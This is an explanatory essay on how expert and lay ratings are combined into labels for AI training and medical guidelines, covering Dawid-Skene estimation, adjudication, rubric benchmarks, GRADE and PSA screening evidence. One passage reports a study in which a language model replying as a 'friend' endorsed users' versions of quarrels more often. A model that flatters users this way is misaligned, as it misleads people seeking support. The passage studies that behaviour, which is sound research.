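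Pooling doctors' opinions helps with real diagnoses. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which the combined independent opinions of several doctors beat individual doctors on a range of diagnostic tasks. But doctors can also share a blind spot. In the study by Boberg and colleagues, the most popular diagnosis for one of the schizophrenia cases was obsessive-compulsive disorder, and asking another thousand doctors would probably have produced the same answer.

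### Estimating who is reliable

A simple majority vote gives every rater the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each rater is without an answer key. In their example, five anaesthetists had read standard forms about 45 patients and graded each patient's fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and nobody knew the true grades.

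The model gives each anaesthetist *k* a table of error rates. The entry π(*k*, *j*, *l*) is the probability that this anaesthetist writes down grade *l* when the true grade is *j*. A further set of numbers, *p*(*j*), gives the share of patients whose true grade is *j*. An algorithm then estimates the error rates and the true grades together:

1. Start with a rough guess at the truth. If four of the five anaesthetists gave a patient grade 2, treat the patient as 80% likely to be a 2.
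2. Take these guesses as correct, and count how often each anaesthetist departs from them and in which direction. This yields first estimates of π and *p*.
3. Use the estimates to improve the guesses. The probability that a patient's true grade is *j* is proportional to *p*(*j*) multiplied by π(*k*, *j*, *l*) for every anaesthetist, where *l* is the grade that anaesthetist gave.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

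The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose three raters check chatbot replies for harm, and the algorithm estimates that 20% of replies are harmful. It also estimates that the first rater catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, while the other two each catch only 50% and wrongly flag 10%. The first rater flags a reply that the other two pass. The weight for "harmful" is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.045, and the weight for "safe" is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.032. Dividing 0.045 by the sum of the two weights gives a 58% probability that the reply is harmful.

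The algorithm suits a pool of raters with very different skills, but it can't detect a blind spot that they all share, because it judges each rater by comparison with the others. It also assumes that a rater has the same error rates on easy and hard cases, which is rarely true of doctors. Above all, it assumes that every case has one true answer. Psychiatrist C in the study by Jafari and colleagues insisted on disclaimers and so gave nearly every reply a 2 for boundaries. The algorithm would estimate that C gives a 2 almost regardless of the other raters' scores. It would therefore treat C's considered opinion about how chatbots should treat users as measurement error, and C's scores would hardly affect the result.

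Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, point out that majority votes, discussions and tie-breaking raters all rest on the assumption that there is a single correct label, hidden by disagreement. They sort tasks by how far this assumption holds. It holds best for facts on the surface of a text, such as how often a name occurs. It holds less well for judgements that instructions can define fairly well but that leave some cases ambiguous, and least for judgements that require people to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

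The PSA question involves all three kinds of judgment. Raters can see whether a reply mentions the father's cancer by reading it. Judging whether it exaggerates what the test can do mostly takes knowledge. Whether it should nudge the man towards having the test depends on values, and a vote on that only shows how many raters lean each way.

Forcing agreement on questions of the last kind can produce silly results. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who classified television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

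### What lay raters notice

Untrained people can be very good at medical tasks in which the answer is visible. In 2012 Miguel Luengo-Oroz, Asier Arranz and John Frean turned microscope images of infected blood into an online game in which players clicked on malaria parasites. Combining 22 games by untrained players for each image gave parasite counts that were more than 99% accurate. Condorcet's arithmetic works here because the players missed different parasites and clicked on different specks of dirt.

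Judging text is harder. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025), in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, showed four medical experts 246 pairs of summaries and asked them to choose the better one or call a tie. Two people without medical training discussed the shorter and simpler pairs and gave a joint answer, which matched the experts' verdict 38.4% of the time, not much more than the one third expected from choosing at random among three options. But all four experts agreed on only 19.2% of the pairs, and the average kappa between two of them ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across the five datasets. The low match between laypeople and experts may therefore be due as much to the task as to the laypeople's lack of medical training.

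*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examines emotional support, where laypeople might seem to be the best judges. GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other language models then scored the replies for comfort, for offering another view of the situation, and for what the paper calls endorsement, which means agreeing with the user's explanation of events or moral verdict on other people, or intensifying the emotion. Replies written as a friend agreed with the user's explanation 13 percentage points more often than those written as a therapist.

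The researchers showed some of these replies to 94 American adults, each of whom read one post and its three answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, the adults gave the friend's replies an average of 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, which is no real difference. They then looked for the specific behaviours, and Chi and colleagues compared the majority verdict of about three lay raters with that of two annotators from a university counselling programme:

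| Behaviour | Lay majority caught, when both experts saw it | Lay majority agreed it was absent, when neither expert saw it | Agreement between the two experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 86% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Another way of looking at it | 67% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Endorsement | 60% | 86% | 0.40 |

If three raters work independently and their majority catches 60% of instances, each of them catches about 57%, so voting at that level adds only about three percentage points.

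The figure for endorsement rests on only 30 instances, of which the lay majority caught 18, so the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The experts didn't agree well about endorsement either. The laypeople's average scores tracked the experts' average (0.41) about as closely as the two experts tracked each other. Nobody asked the experts which replies were more helpful, so the study doesn't show that they would have preferred the therapist's. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing with someone who has been treated unfairly may be the right thing to do.

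Even so, it is fairly clear that training a reward model on lay preferences between such replies won't discourage an AI from endorsing a user's version of a quarrel. Developers who want to limit this endorsement have to define it first and check for it separately.

Crowds are therefore well suited to finding visible objects, checking whether a reply contains a stated item, and other tasks with clear answers that can be explained in a minute. They are also the right people to judge whether a layperson can understand a reply or finds it cold. They can't be expected to notice a wrong dose, a missing warning, or a pattern they never learned was harmful.

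### Eleven consultants, eleven models

Deciding whom to believe is still a problem when specialists replace the crowd. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) used grades from 11 intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant had graded the same 60 snapshots of patients from A (fairly stable) to E (severely unstable), based on heart rate, blood pressure, two oxygen readings and the doses of two drugs. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each consultant's grades, then ran all 11 classifiers on 2,600 records from another database. Half of the records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died.

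The classifiers agreed poorly, with an average kappa of 0.255 between pairs and values around zero for some pairs. They agreed less about patients who were about to leave than about those who were about to die. A system trained on one consultant's judgement would be noticeably different from one trained on a colleague's.

A single expert can at least be consistent, but two experts can be consistent in different ways. Some consultants graded in a pattern that a classifier could reproduce well, and Sylolypavan and colleagues call such grades learnable. Consultant C2 gave the middle grade to 3.3% of the snapshots and the worst grade to 10%, while C8 gave the middle grade to 36.7% and the worst to 1.7%. Both sets of grades were highly learnable, but the two resulting classifiers agreed with a kappa of 0.27. A developer who used only one of these consultants would have consistent data and no way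 to tell from it that another consistent consultant graded differently.

A classifier trained on the majority grade of all 11 consultants still performed poorly, scoring 0.254 on the new records. When the researchers used the majority grade of only the consultants whose labels were most learnable, the score rose to 0.438. They recommend testing whether each expert's labels are learnable before combining them.

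That advice is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The score is in effect the share of records a classifier got right, where only an A counted as correct for patients who left alive and only an E for those who died. Half of the patients left alive, so a classifier that always answered A would have scored 0.5 and beaten both. The consultants had graded how ill patients were, not predicted what would happen in the next hour, and most of them seldom used the extreme grades. Voting may have made those grades even rarer, because an A or an E survives only if it gets more votes than any other grade. In one further test, with five hours of readings per patient, the consultants with more learnable grades tended to produce worse classifiers.

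Sylolypavan and colleagues also suggest that there may be no "super expert" in intensive care whose judgement should settle disputes. They couldn't test this directly because the anonymous data didn't show who was senior. Their best-supported finding is that the choice of consultant changed the model.

### Voting on a reply piece by piece

Grades and yes-or-no verdicts are easy to count. Nobody can take the majority of five written replies, though. A developer can let raters pick a favourite, which makes one doctor's reply the standard, or can break the reply into criteria and hold a vote on each. The second approach fits rubrics well but has a trap of its own, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Suppose three doctors consider the man who asked about a PSA test, and each would advise the test only if his risk is clearly raised and the possible harms are acceptable:

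| | His risk is clearly raised | The possible harms are acceptable | Advise the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| Second doctor | yes | no | no |
| Third doctor | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

The majority's view is incoherent even though each doctor's is coherent. A rubric made from these votes would reward a reply for telling the man that his risk is raised and the harms are acceptable, but that he shouldn't have the test.

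A majority rule can record an opinion that nobody holds. In the study by Chen and colleagues, four experts sometimes split evenly over which of two summaries was better, and the rule counted this as a tie. In at least 12 of the 246 pairs, it therefore recorded the summaries as equally good, although each expert had preferred one of them.

### Sending disputed cases back

In adjudication, raters discuss their conflicting judgements or a further reviewer decides. This is routine in medical imaging. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021) describes panels of three experts as a common reference standard when no better test exists, but warns that the loudest member may sway the others. In a retinal photography study cited by Schaekermann and colleagues, discussion among experts caught more eye disease than a majority vote did.

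Schaekermann and colleagues built a procedure to keep the discussion and lose the loudest member. Their raters were 36 sleep technologists, whose job is to divide a night's recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone into 30-second windows and assign each window to one of five sleep stages. In early trials, three technologists met in person and then by video. They made jokes about one another's grading style and tended to give way to whoever seemed most experienced. The final version therefore ran online and in writing, under pseudonyms:

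1. Three technologists classify the whole recording separately.
2. The software picks out every window on which they don't all agree.
3. One technologist goes through these windows, sees the others' choices, and confirms or changes their own. To save a choice, they have to cite at least one of 36 rules taken from the official scoring manual and say how far the recording meets its conditions.
4. The second technologist does the same and can read the first one's reasons, and then the third takes a turn.

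Twelve panels reviewed 10,349 windows. They disagreed at first on 4,543 (44%), and after the three rounds they still disagreed on 1,667 (37% of the disputed windows). The changes were large enough to matter to patients, because doctors use the share of the night classified as REM sleep to help diagnose several brain diseases, and that share changed by between −7.5% and +1.4%.

The written reasons also showed what the disputes were about. Technologists who disagreed about whether slow brain waves were present were by far the least likely to settle on a sleep stage. Some disputes arose from differences in how the recording was displayed. The technologists could switch a frequency filter on or off, which changed how the same recording looked, and panels whose members used different settings disagreed more often and resolved fewer of their disagreements.

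The study had no comparison group and no independent ground truth, so it can't show that the final labels were more accurate. We also can't tell how often technologists were persuaded and how often they just gave in after seeing they were outnumbered. One participant reported, "Sometimes I still disagreed. Other times I changed my perspective."

### HealthBench Professional and reviewed rubrics

OpenAI used a form of adjudication for HealthBench Professional, which it released in April 2026 to test how well models help clinicians with consultations, paperwork and research. Physicians wrote the conversations and then scored them at several levels, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). *MDIA* (2026), a paper about a diagnostic system tested on the benchmark, adds that specialists adjudicated and that OpenAI cut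 the number of conversations from 15,079 to 525. Physicians developed a separate rubric for each of the 525.

The benchmark also measures how single experts perform. Answers written by physicians earned an average score of 0.437, less than half of the points available under rubrics written by other physicians. Length may be part of the reason. A busy doctor writes what the situation requires, while a rubric that several people have worked on lists everything that any of them thought worth mentioning. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the length of a response can influence automated scores and uses a version of the benchmark's score that corrects for it. OpenAI also selected informative cases, which are usually hard. But some of the missing points may reflect a different idea of a good answer, in which case a model trained on one physician's replies would learn to give answers that score poorly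 on another's rubric.

Two other recent benchmarks describe their reviews in more detail. For *MedRealMM* (2026), which covers online consultations in China, a language model drafts a rubric from the original doctor's answer. Physicians then point out missing criteria and wrong weights, and the model revises the rubric until they have no more changes. This uses physicians' time efficiently, but people who edit a draft tend to accept its general shape, and physicians may stop requesting changes out of fatigue as well as approval.

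*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) divides the work among 14 clinicians. Two define the tasks and principles, seven specialists write the criteria, three verify the evidence behind them, and two independent reviewers decide disputes. Everyone declares conflicts of interest, and a reviewer with a direct conflict takes no part in the final decision. This procedure is much closer to how medical guidelines are written, but it is far from standard practice.

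### The same verdict for different reasons

A majority vote and Dawid and Skene's algorithm use only the raters' verdicts. Neither requires the raters to have read the same research or records the reasons for their answers. Adjudication can leave the same gaps, since three doctors may talk until they agree and pass on only the label. Schaekermann and colleagues could require a rule for every decision because sleep medicine already had a manual of rules, but no such manual exists for judging a chatbot's reply to a man with a delusion about aircraft.

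The reasons experts give when they disagree are worth keeping after they settle the disagreement. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) describes an experiment with ten eye-care workers who weren't specialists. Some only learned which images they had got wrong, while others also read the experts' discussions of those images. The second group came to understand the diagnoses significantly better.

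With the PSA question, the reasons missing from a vote could change the answer. Suppose two doctors vote to recommend the test and one votes against. One supporter is thinking of a large European trial in which screening reduced deaths from prostate cancer. The other has read no trial but once had a patient whose cancer was found too late. The doctor who voted against is thinking of an American trial that found no reduction, and may not know that many men in its unscreened group had PSA tests anyway. The two-to-one count leaves out all of these reasons, and a fourth vote wouldn't supply them. The doctors would first have to look at both trials together and decide how much to trust each one.

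## How does medicine turn evidence into a recommendation?

The three doctors who voted on the PSA test each had a different piece of evidence in mind, and they didn't have to discuss it with each other. Members of a guideline panel must agree on a question, read the same summary of all the relevant trials, and say how far they trust it before deciding what to advise. The most widely used system for this is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Its guidance grew over 20 years through a long series of papers, and by 2025 it was badly organised and partly out of date. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) gives this as the reason for producing a shorter version, Core GRADE, which The BMJ published that year in seven parts.

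GRADE separates a panel's confidence in an estimated effect from the strength of its recommendation (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013, *GRADE Handbook*). A panel may be quite sure that a drug prevents two migraines a month and still hesitate to recommend it, because the drug makes many people drowsy.

### Choosing the question and the outcomes

A guideline question names a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (PICO for short). For example, a trial can answer "In men aged 55 to 69 without a diagnosis of prostate cancer, does an invitation to regular PSA testing reduce deaths from prostate cancer, compared with no invitation?", but it can't answer the broader question "Is PSA screening a good idea?" The question needs this much detail because trials test different interventions. The largest PSA trial, in Britain, offered men a single test, while the other large trials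 offered repeated ones.

Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) say in *Core GRADE 1* that panels should also consider at this stage whether the effect will differ between groups of patients. Suppose screening cuts deaths from prostate cancer by 13%. If 16 in every 1,000 men would otherwise die of it, screening prevents about two of those deaths. Among men at twice the risk, it prevents about four per 1,000, although the relative effect is the same. On Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* Q&A page, Guyatt tells users to expect differences in baseline risk far more often than differences in relative effect. He says they should drop the idea that relative effects differ if they can't say in advance which group's will be larger, and why.

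The panel also lists its outcomes before it sees the results. These should be things patients care about, such as death or incontinence, and not just a change in a blood test. In 2018 The BMJ convened a panel on PSA screening for its Rapid Recommendations series, which responds quickly to new trials. The panel named eight critical outcomes, including death from any cause, death from prostate cancer, complications of biopsies and treatment, and quality of life. It also listed false alarms, missed cancers and anxiety as important but less critical.

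For each outcome, the panel needs a minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would consider important. In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt (2025) has panels begin moving towards a recommendation by choosing this difference and considering the evidence on patients' values. Without this threshold, a panel can recommend a treatment because its effect is statistically reliable, even though no patient would think it worth the trouble.

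### Collecting the trials

The estimates come from a systematic review. The reviewers write a plan, search several databases and select studies by rules they fixed in advance, which makes it harder to leave out a trial because of its result. If the trials are similar enough, the reviewers combine them in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which larger trials usually count for more. This gives a relative effect and a 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies. The reviewers then apply the relative effect to a baseline risk to estimate how many people per 1,000 are helped or harmed.

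The BMJ panel asked for two reviews. One pooled five trials with 721,718 men. The other looked for research on how men weigh the benefits and harms of screening, which a review of trials can't show.

### Rating the certainty

Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low because people who choose a treatment often differ from those who don't in ways that statistical adjustment can't fully correct for. Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons.

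Risk of bias means flaws in the way researchers ran the studies, such as losing track of many patients or letting doctors know which group the next patient would join. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) advises sorting the studies into low and high risk. If the high-risk studies carry more than about 55% or 65% of the weight, reviewers usually lower the certainty rating. If there is plenty of low-risk evidence, they compare the results of the two groups. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, patients on the drugs left hospital 1.0 day sooner in the low-risk trials and 4.4 days sooner in the high-risk ones, so the reviewers used only the low-risk trials and kept the rating. If the two groups of trials had agreed, the reviewers could have used all of them and still kept the rating, because the flaws would have made little apparent difference.

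Inconsistency means that trial results differ by more than chance would explain and nobody can account for the difference. The European and American PSA trials conflict in this way, though part of the gap arose because at least 50%, and possibly 80%, of the "unscreened" men in the American trial were tested anyway.

Evidence is indirect when it doesn't quite match the panel's question, because the studies involved different patients, tested another version of the treatment or measured a substitute outcome. The European trial began in the 1990s, when a raised PSA usually led straight to a biopsy. A man with a raised PSA today may have an MRI scan first, which can spare him the biopsy, so the harms found in the trial may differ from those he faces.

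Imprecision depends on what the panel considers important. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses another review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, in which the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 6 to 52. If the minimal important difference is 5 deaths, the whole interval lies above it and the rating stays the same. If it is 10, the interval includes effects too small to matter and the rating drops one level. The rating usually drops two levels when the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. In a review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, the estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Guyatt and colleagues also distrust very large effects in small samples, because later trials often fail to repeat them. Even if the interval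 looks fine, they lower the rating when all the trials together have fewer patients than a single well-planned trial would need.

Publication bias is the hardest to judge because the evidence for it is missing. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, which it considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Reviewers seldom have access to such records, so they look for warning signs, such as a set of small trials all paid for by the manufacturer.

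The rating of evidence from non-randomised studies can also go up. If the studies are otherwise sound, a relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can raise it by one level, and a relative risk above 5 or below 0.2 can raise it by two, because hidden differences between patients seldom produce effects that large. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which is enough to raise the rating by one level. A dose-response gradient, where more of the cause brings more of the effect, can also raise the rating, but it can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer in people who drank more coffee, because smoking caused the cancer and heavy smokers drank more coffee. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists a third reason, which is part of standard GRADE but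 not Core GRADE. The rating can go up if all the remaining differences between the groups would have made the effect look smaller, for example if patients on a drug did better even though they were sicker to begin with.

The final certainty rating determines how reviewers word a finding. They write that a treatment "has" a benefit when certainty is high, "likely has" one when it is moderate, and "may have" one when it is low. When certainty is very low, they write that they are very uncertain.

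### Strong and conditional recommendations

A panel makes a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional one (called "weak" in older papers) when the balance is less clear. According to Guyatt, the main considerations are the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and patients' values. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary, and matter most when a panel advises on a whole population. *What is GRADE?* says panels should make an explicit judgement on each criterion they use and publish the evidence behind it. The forms for this are called evidence-to-decision frameworks, and a reader who disagrees with a recommendation can use them to find the judgement that led to it.

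A doctor can expect nearly every informed patient to accept a strong recommendation, but has to find out what the individual patient wants when the recommendation is conditional.

That is why low certainty normally rules out a strong recommendation. If the true effect could be much smaller than the estimate, or even run the other way, the panel can't know that nearly everyone would choose the treatment. Doctors who follow a strong recommendation may also never mention the doubt to their patients. But there are five recognised exceptions, which MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline-writing software, sets out with examples:

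| Situation | Strong recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The disease threatens life and the treatment might help | for the treatment | Oseltamivir for avian influenza, on evidence from seasonal flu |
| The benefit is uncertain but the harm is well established | against the treatment | Azathioprine plus prednisone for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs |
| Two options may work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | for the safer or cheaper one | Eradicating the bacterium *H. pylori*, instead of radiotherapy, for an early lymphoma |
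| Two options certainly work equally well, and one may be more harmful | against the riskier one | Some newer anticoagulants for women who are pregnant or planning to be |
| The treatment might do catastrophic harm | against the treatment | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

In each case the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. In all but the first, the panel also favours the less harmful course, so the exceptions do little to justify recommending an unproven treatment simply because the panel likes it.

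Canada's task force on preventive care used this latitude for PSA screening in 2014. *Screening for prostate cancer*, the protocol for its update, records that the task force strongly recommended against the test for men under 55 and men 70 and over, based on low-quality evidence. For men aged 55 to 69, it had moderate-quality evidence but recommended against the test only weakly. One study had found a small potential benefit in that age group, and the task force gave it relatively little weight.

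### The PSA test for a man of 60

Suppose a man of about 60 with no symptoms and no family history asks about PSA testing. The best evidence for him comes from the European trial, which randomly assigned about 162,000 men aged 55 to 69 to repeated invitations for testing or to no invitation. The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening* reports that, after a median of 23 years, men in the screening group were 13% less likely to die of prostate cancer. Their absolute risk was 0.22 percentage points lower, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.34. One death was prevented for every 456 men invited, or for every 12 additional men diagnosed.

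The harms are harder to count. The trial shows how many more men learned that they had cancer, but the BMJ panel had to estimate complications from other studies and a model of what happens after a positive test. The table combines the trial results and these estimates for 1,000 men, so its rows cover different periods.

| Outcome per 1,000 men | Effect of screening | Period | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
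| Death from prostate cancer | about 2 fewer (roughly 14 instead of 16) | 23 years | see below |
| Diagnosis of prostate cancer | about 26 more | 23 years | moderate, if judged like the 10-year result |
| Diagnosis of advanced cancer | 3 fewer | 10 years | moderate |
| Death from any cause | no difference | 10 years | moderate |
| Pain after a biopsy | 45 more | within a month | low |
| Hospital treatment for sepsis after a biopsy | 1 more | within a month | low |
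| Erections too weak for intercourse, after treatment | 25 more | any time | low |
| Urinary incontinence after treatment | 3 more | any time | low |

Screening makes no visible difference to deaths from all causes, but one or two fewer deaths would be very hard to detect among the 129 per 1,000 that occurred within ten years. Many of the 26 extra cancers would never have caused symptoms, but nobody can say how many. *The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer in Adults*, a systematic review from 2026, rates the evidence on this overdiagnosis as very low certainty. In the Finnish part of the trial, estimates ranged from 4 to 26 extra cancers per 1,000 men, depending on when the men were born and how long researchers followed them.

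To rate the evidence on deaths, start at high because this is a randomised trial. The BMJ panel lowered the trial's earlier results by one level for risk of bias. The researchers may not have properly concealed which group the next man would join, and men in the two groups may have received treatment of different quality. If the same applies at 23 years, the rating is moderate so far. What happens next depends on how many deaths per 1,000 screening would have to prevent to be worth having. The confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 3.4:

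| Smallest number of deaths prevented that matters | Where the interval lies | Certainty | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per 1,000 | entirely above | moderate | Screening likely has an important benefit |
| 2 per 1,000 | on both sides | low | Screening may have an important benefit |
| 5 per 1,000 | entirely below | moderate | Screening likely has little or no benefit |

All three conclusions follow the Core GRADE rules. They differ only in a value judgement, which can't come from the trial. The three thresholds here are invented, but a real panel would have to choose a threshold, and it ought to reflect what men want.

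Men's preferences are also unclear. In the BMJ panel's second review, men in one study were willing to accept between 65 and 233 unnecessary biopsies to prevent one death from prostate cancer. In the European trial, about 28% of screened men had at least one positive test, 89% of those agreed to a biopsy, and only 24% of biopsies found cancer. Roughly 190 men per 1,000 therefore had a biopsy that found no cancer, or about 85 for each death prevented, which is near the lower end of that range. Judging on biopsies alone, many men in the preference study would probably have accepted screening. But when men in other studies saw decision aids that also described outcomes such as diagnoses, only 37% to 44% wanted the test, even though the aids listed a benefit of 7 to 10 fewer deaths per 1,000, several times the real one.

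Age matters as well, because the benefit comes late. One death had been prevented for every 628 men invited after 16 years, and for every 456 after 23 years, when a man invited at 60 would be 83. If he has serious heart disease, he could have all of the harms but die too early to get much of the benefit.

### Different advice from overlapping evidence

In May 2018 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent body of volunteer experts, gave prostate cancer screening at ages 55 to 69 a grade of C, meaning it was at least moderately certain that the net benefit was small. In *Screening for Prostate Cancer*, it left the decision to each man and told clinicians not to screen men who don't express a preference for screening. Four months later the BMJ panel made a weak recommendation against systematic screening and added that doctors needn't raise the subject with their patients.

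Part of the difference lies in the evidence. The Task Force estimated from the European trial that screening prevents about 1.3 deaths per 1,000 men over 13 years. The BMJ reviewers pooled every relevant trial at its longest follow-up, including the new British trial, in which only 36% of the men invited for the single test took it. They found no difference in deaths from prostate cancer, with low certainty because of bias and inconsistency. The panel also looked at the European trial separately and concluded that screening probably prevents one death per 1,000 men over ten years, which is close to the Task Force's estimate.

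The recommendations also differ because the BMJ panel judged what most men would choose, while the Task Force took no view on this. The panel, which included men at risk of prostate cancer, believed that most well-informed men would decline a small and uncertain benefit with clear harms. The two bodies use different scales, too. A C grade from the Task Force is neither for nor against, whereas a GRADE panel has to come down on one side even when it considers either choice reasonable. Their advice is more similar than it sounds, since both want an interested man to decide for himself with a doctor's help.

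*GRADE guidelines 15* quotes the slogan "globalize the evidence, localize the decisions" for cases like this. Evidence summaries should be much the same everywhere, while recommendations may vary with local circumstances and values. Here the summaries also differed, which is harder to defend than a difference in recommendations.

Neither document takes account of the 23-year results. The US Preventive Services Task Force published a research plan for an update in December 2023 and was still working on it in August 2026. On 12 November, before the Task Force finished, the American Cancer Society (2026) went from advising a discussion of the test to directly recommending screening every two years for men aged 50 to 69 at average risk, once they understand the benefits and harms. It cites stronger evidence of benefit and better ways to avoid unnecessary biopsies and treatment. The trial's investigators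 were more cautious. Tampere University, where some of them work, reports that they want to develop screening based on each man's risk, to limit overdiagnosis.

The new American guideline also covers the 52-year-old whose father had prostate cancer. If he isn't Black and his father is the only close relative affected, it recommends screening every year when the father was diagnosed before 65, and every two years when he was diagnosed later. But the BMJ panel found no randomised data on whether screening works better or worse for men with a family history, so the stricter schedule is based on their higher risk rather than on trials in such men.

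### Who sits on the panel

The BMJ panel consisted of patient partners, general practitioners, general internists, urologists, epidemiologists, methodologists and statisticians. The Task Force draws its members from primary care and prevention. When it advised against PSA screening in 2012, urologists complained that it had no urologist. Its defenders could reply that urologists earn part of their income from treating what screening finds.

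The best-known rules on panel membership are in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*, published in 2011 by the US Institute of Medicine (now the National Academy of Medicine). Its eight standards cover transparency, conflicts of interest, the make-up of the panel, the panel's relationship with the systematic reviewers, the rating of evidence and recommendations, clear wording, outside review and updating. Under these standards, a panel should include methodologists, clinicians from several disciplines, and people from the affected population. At a minimum, a current or former patient and a representative of a patient organisation should help to frame the questions and review the draft.

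The Institute's rules on conflicts of interest require more than disclosure. Candidates declare all relevant interests before appointment. Members sell any investments that the guideline could affect and leave paid marketing or advisory roles with the companies concerned. Ideally nobody on the panel has a conflict, but the Institute accepts that some panels need specialists who earn much of their income from the treatment under review. These specialists must be a minority and cannot chair the panel. Funders have no part in writing the guideline. The BMJ panel went further and had no members with financial conflicts. It couldn't exclude intellectual conflicts, such as having spent a career defending a test, so it tried to minimize them.

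Guideline panels fell far short of this when the standards came out. Neuman and colleagues (2011) examined 14 North American guidelines on diabetes and high cholesterol and found that 150 of the 288 panel members had financial conflicts of interest. Eight of the 73 members who had formally declared no conflicts turned out to have one. On panels with government sponsors, 16% of members had conflicts, compared with 69% on the others.

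It is uncertain whether such ties change the advice. In a systematic review for The BMJ, Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) found that guidelines whose authors had financial ties to a manufacturer were 1.26 times as likely to favour its product, but the confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, and the analysis covered only 86 guidelines. When the researchers added advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews, the ratio was again 1.26, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.44. An association is therefore likely, but the data are observational. A company's money may influence an expert's views, or the company may hire an expert who already favours its drug.

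The same review found one study of professional interests, also about screening. Guidelines with a radiologist among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast screening. The study covered only 12 guidelines and the interval ran from 0.92 to 4.77, so this is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that a developer who excludes people with company shares also needs to consider which specialties are on the panel.

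### Would other raters reach the same rating?

Every step of GRADE requires judgement, even though it has a starting level and takes points off like a calculation. Guyatt and colleagues mention three reviews that counted a study as high risk after one, two and three bad marks respectively. They don't think anyone will ever establish the right number. They also report that raters using RoB 2, a leading tool for judging bias in trials, agree poorly, and they consider the tool too complicated. On the Clarity Research page, a reviewer asks about a single small trial whose rating seems too high. Guyatt replies that ratings should reflect the "educated, thoughtful gestalts" of the people who make them. If a rating contradicts their informed impression, he says, they have applied the system wrongly and should look again for reasons to lower it. This is sensible advice for avoiding absurd results,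 but it means that two teams with different impressions can both follow the rules and disagree.

Tests of how well GRADE raters agree have had mixed results. In an early pilot, Atkins and colleagues (2005) had 17 people judge the evidence on 12 questions. Kappa for the quality of the evidence ranged from 0 to 0.82 across the questions. Mustafa and colleagues (2013) had 25 raters, some of them students and others members of the GRADE Working Group, judge the same evidence with and without GRADE. The reliability of a single rater was about 0.3 without it and about 0.7 with it. This is much higher than the psychiatrists' 0.27 for chatbot replies, and students were nearly as reliable as the Working Group members. But people close to GRADE ran the study, and the raters worked from finished systematic reviews, in which the studies had already been gathered and summarized.

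Berkman and colleagues (2013) had experienced American reviewers apply a closely related system to messier evidence. The reviewers agreed reasonably well when a meta-analysis of randomised trials was available. They often reached very different conclusions when they had to combine trials with observational studies, when the studies measured outcomes in different ways, or when there seemed to be no effect. Most questions people ask a chatbot would fall into this harder group, if anyone has studied them at all.

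Agreement on the evidence also doesn't guarantee agreement on the recommendation. The raters in the 2005 pilot agreed fairly well on which outcomes mattered, but poorly on the balance of benefits and harms and on what to recommend. They settled most of these differences easily once they talked. Core GRADE specifies what a panel should discuss, but not how to run the discussion or when to vote.

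## How do formal consensus methods work, and do they improve judgement?

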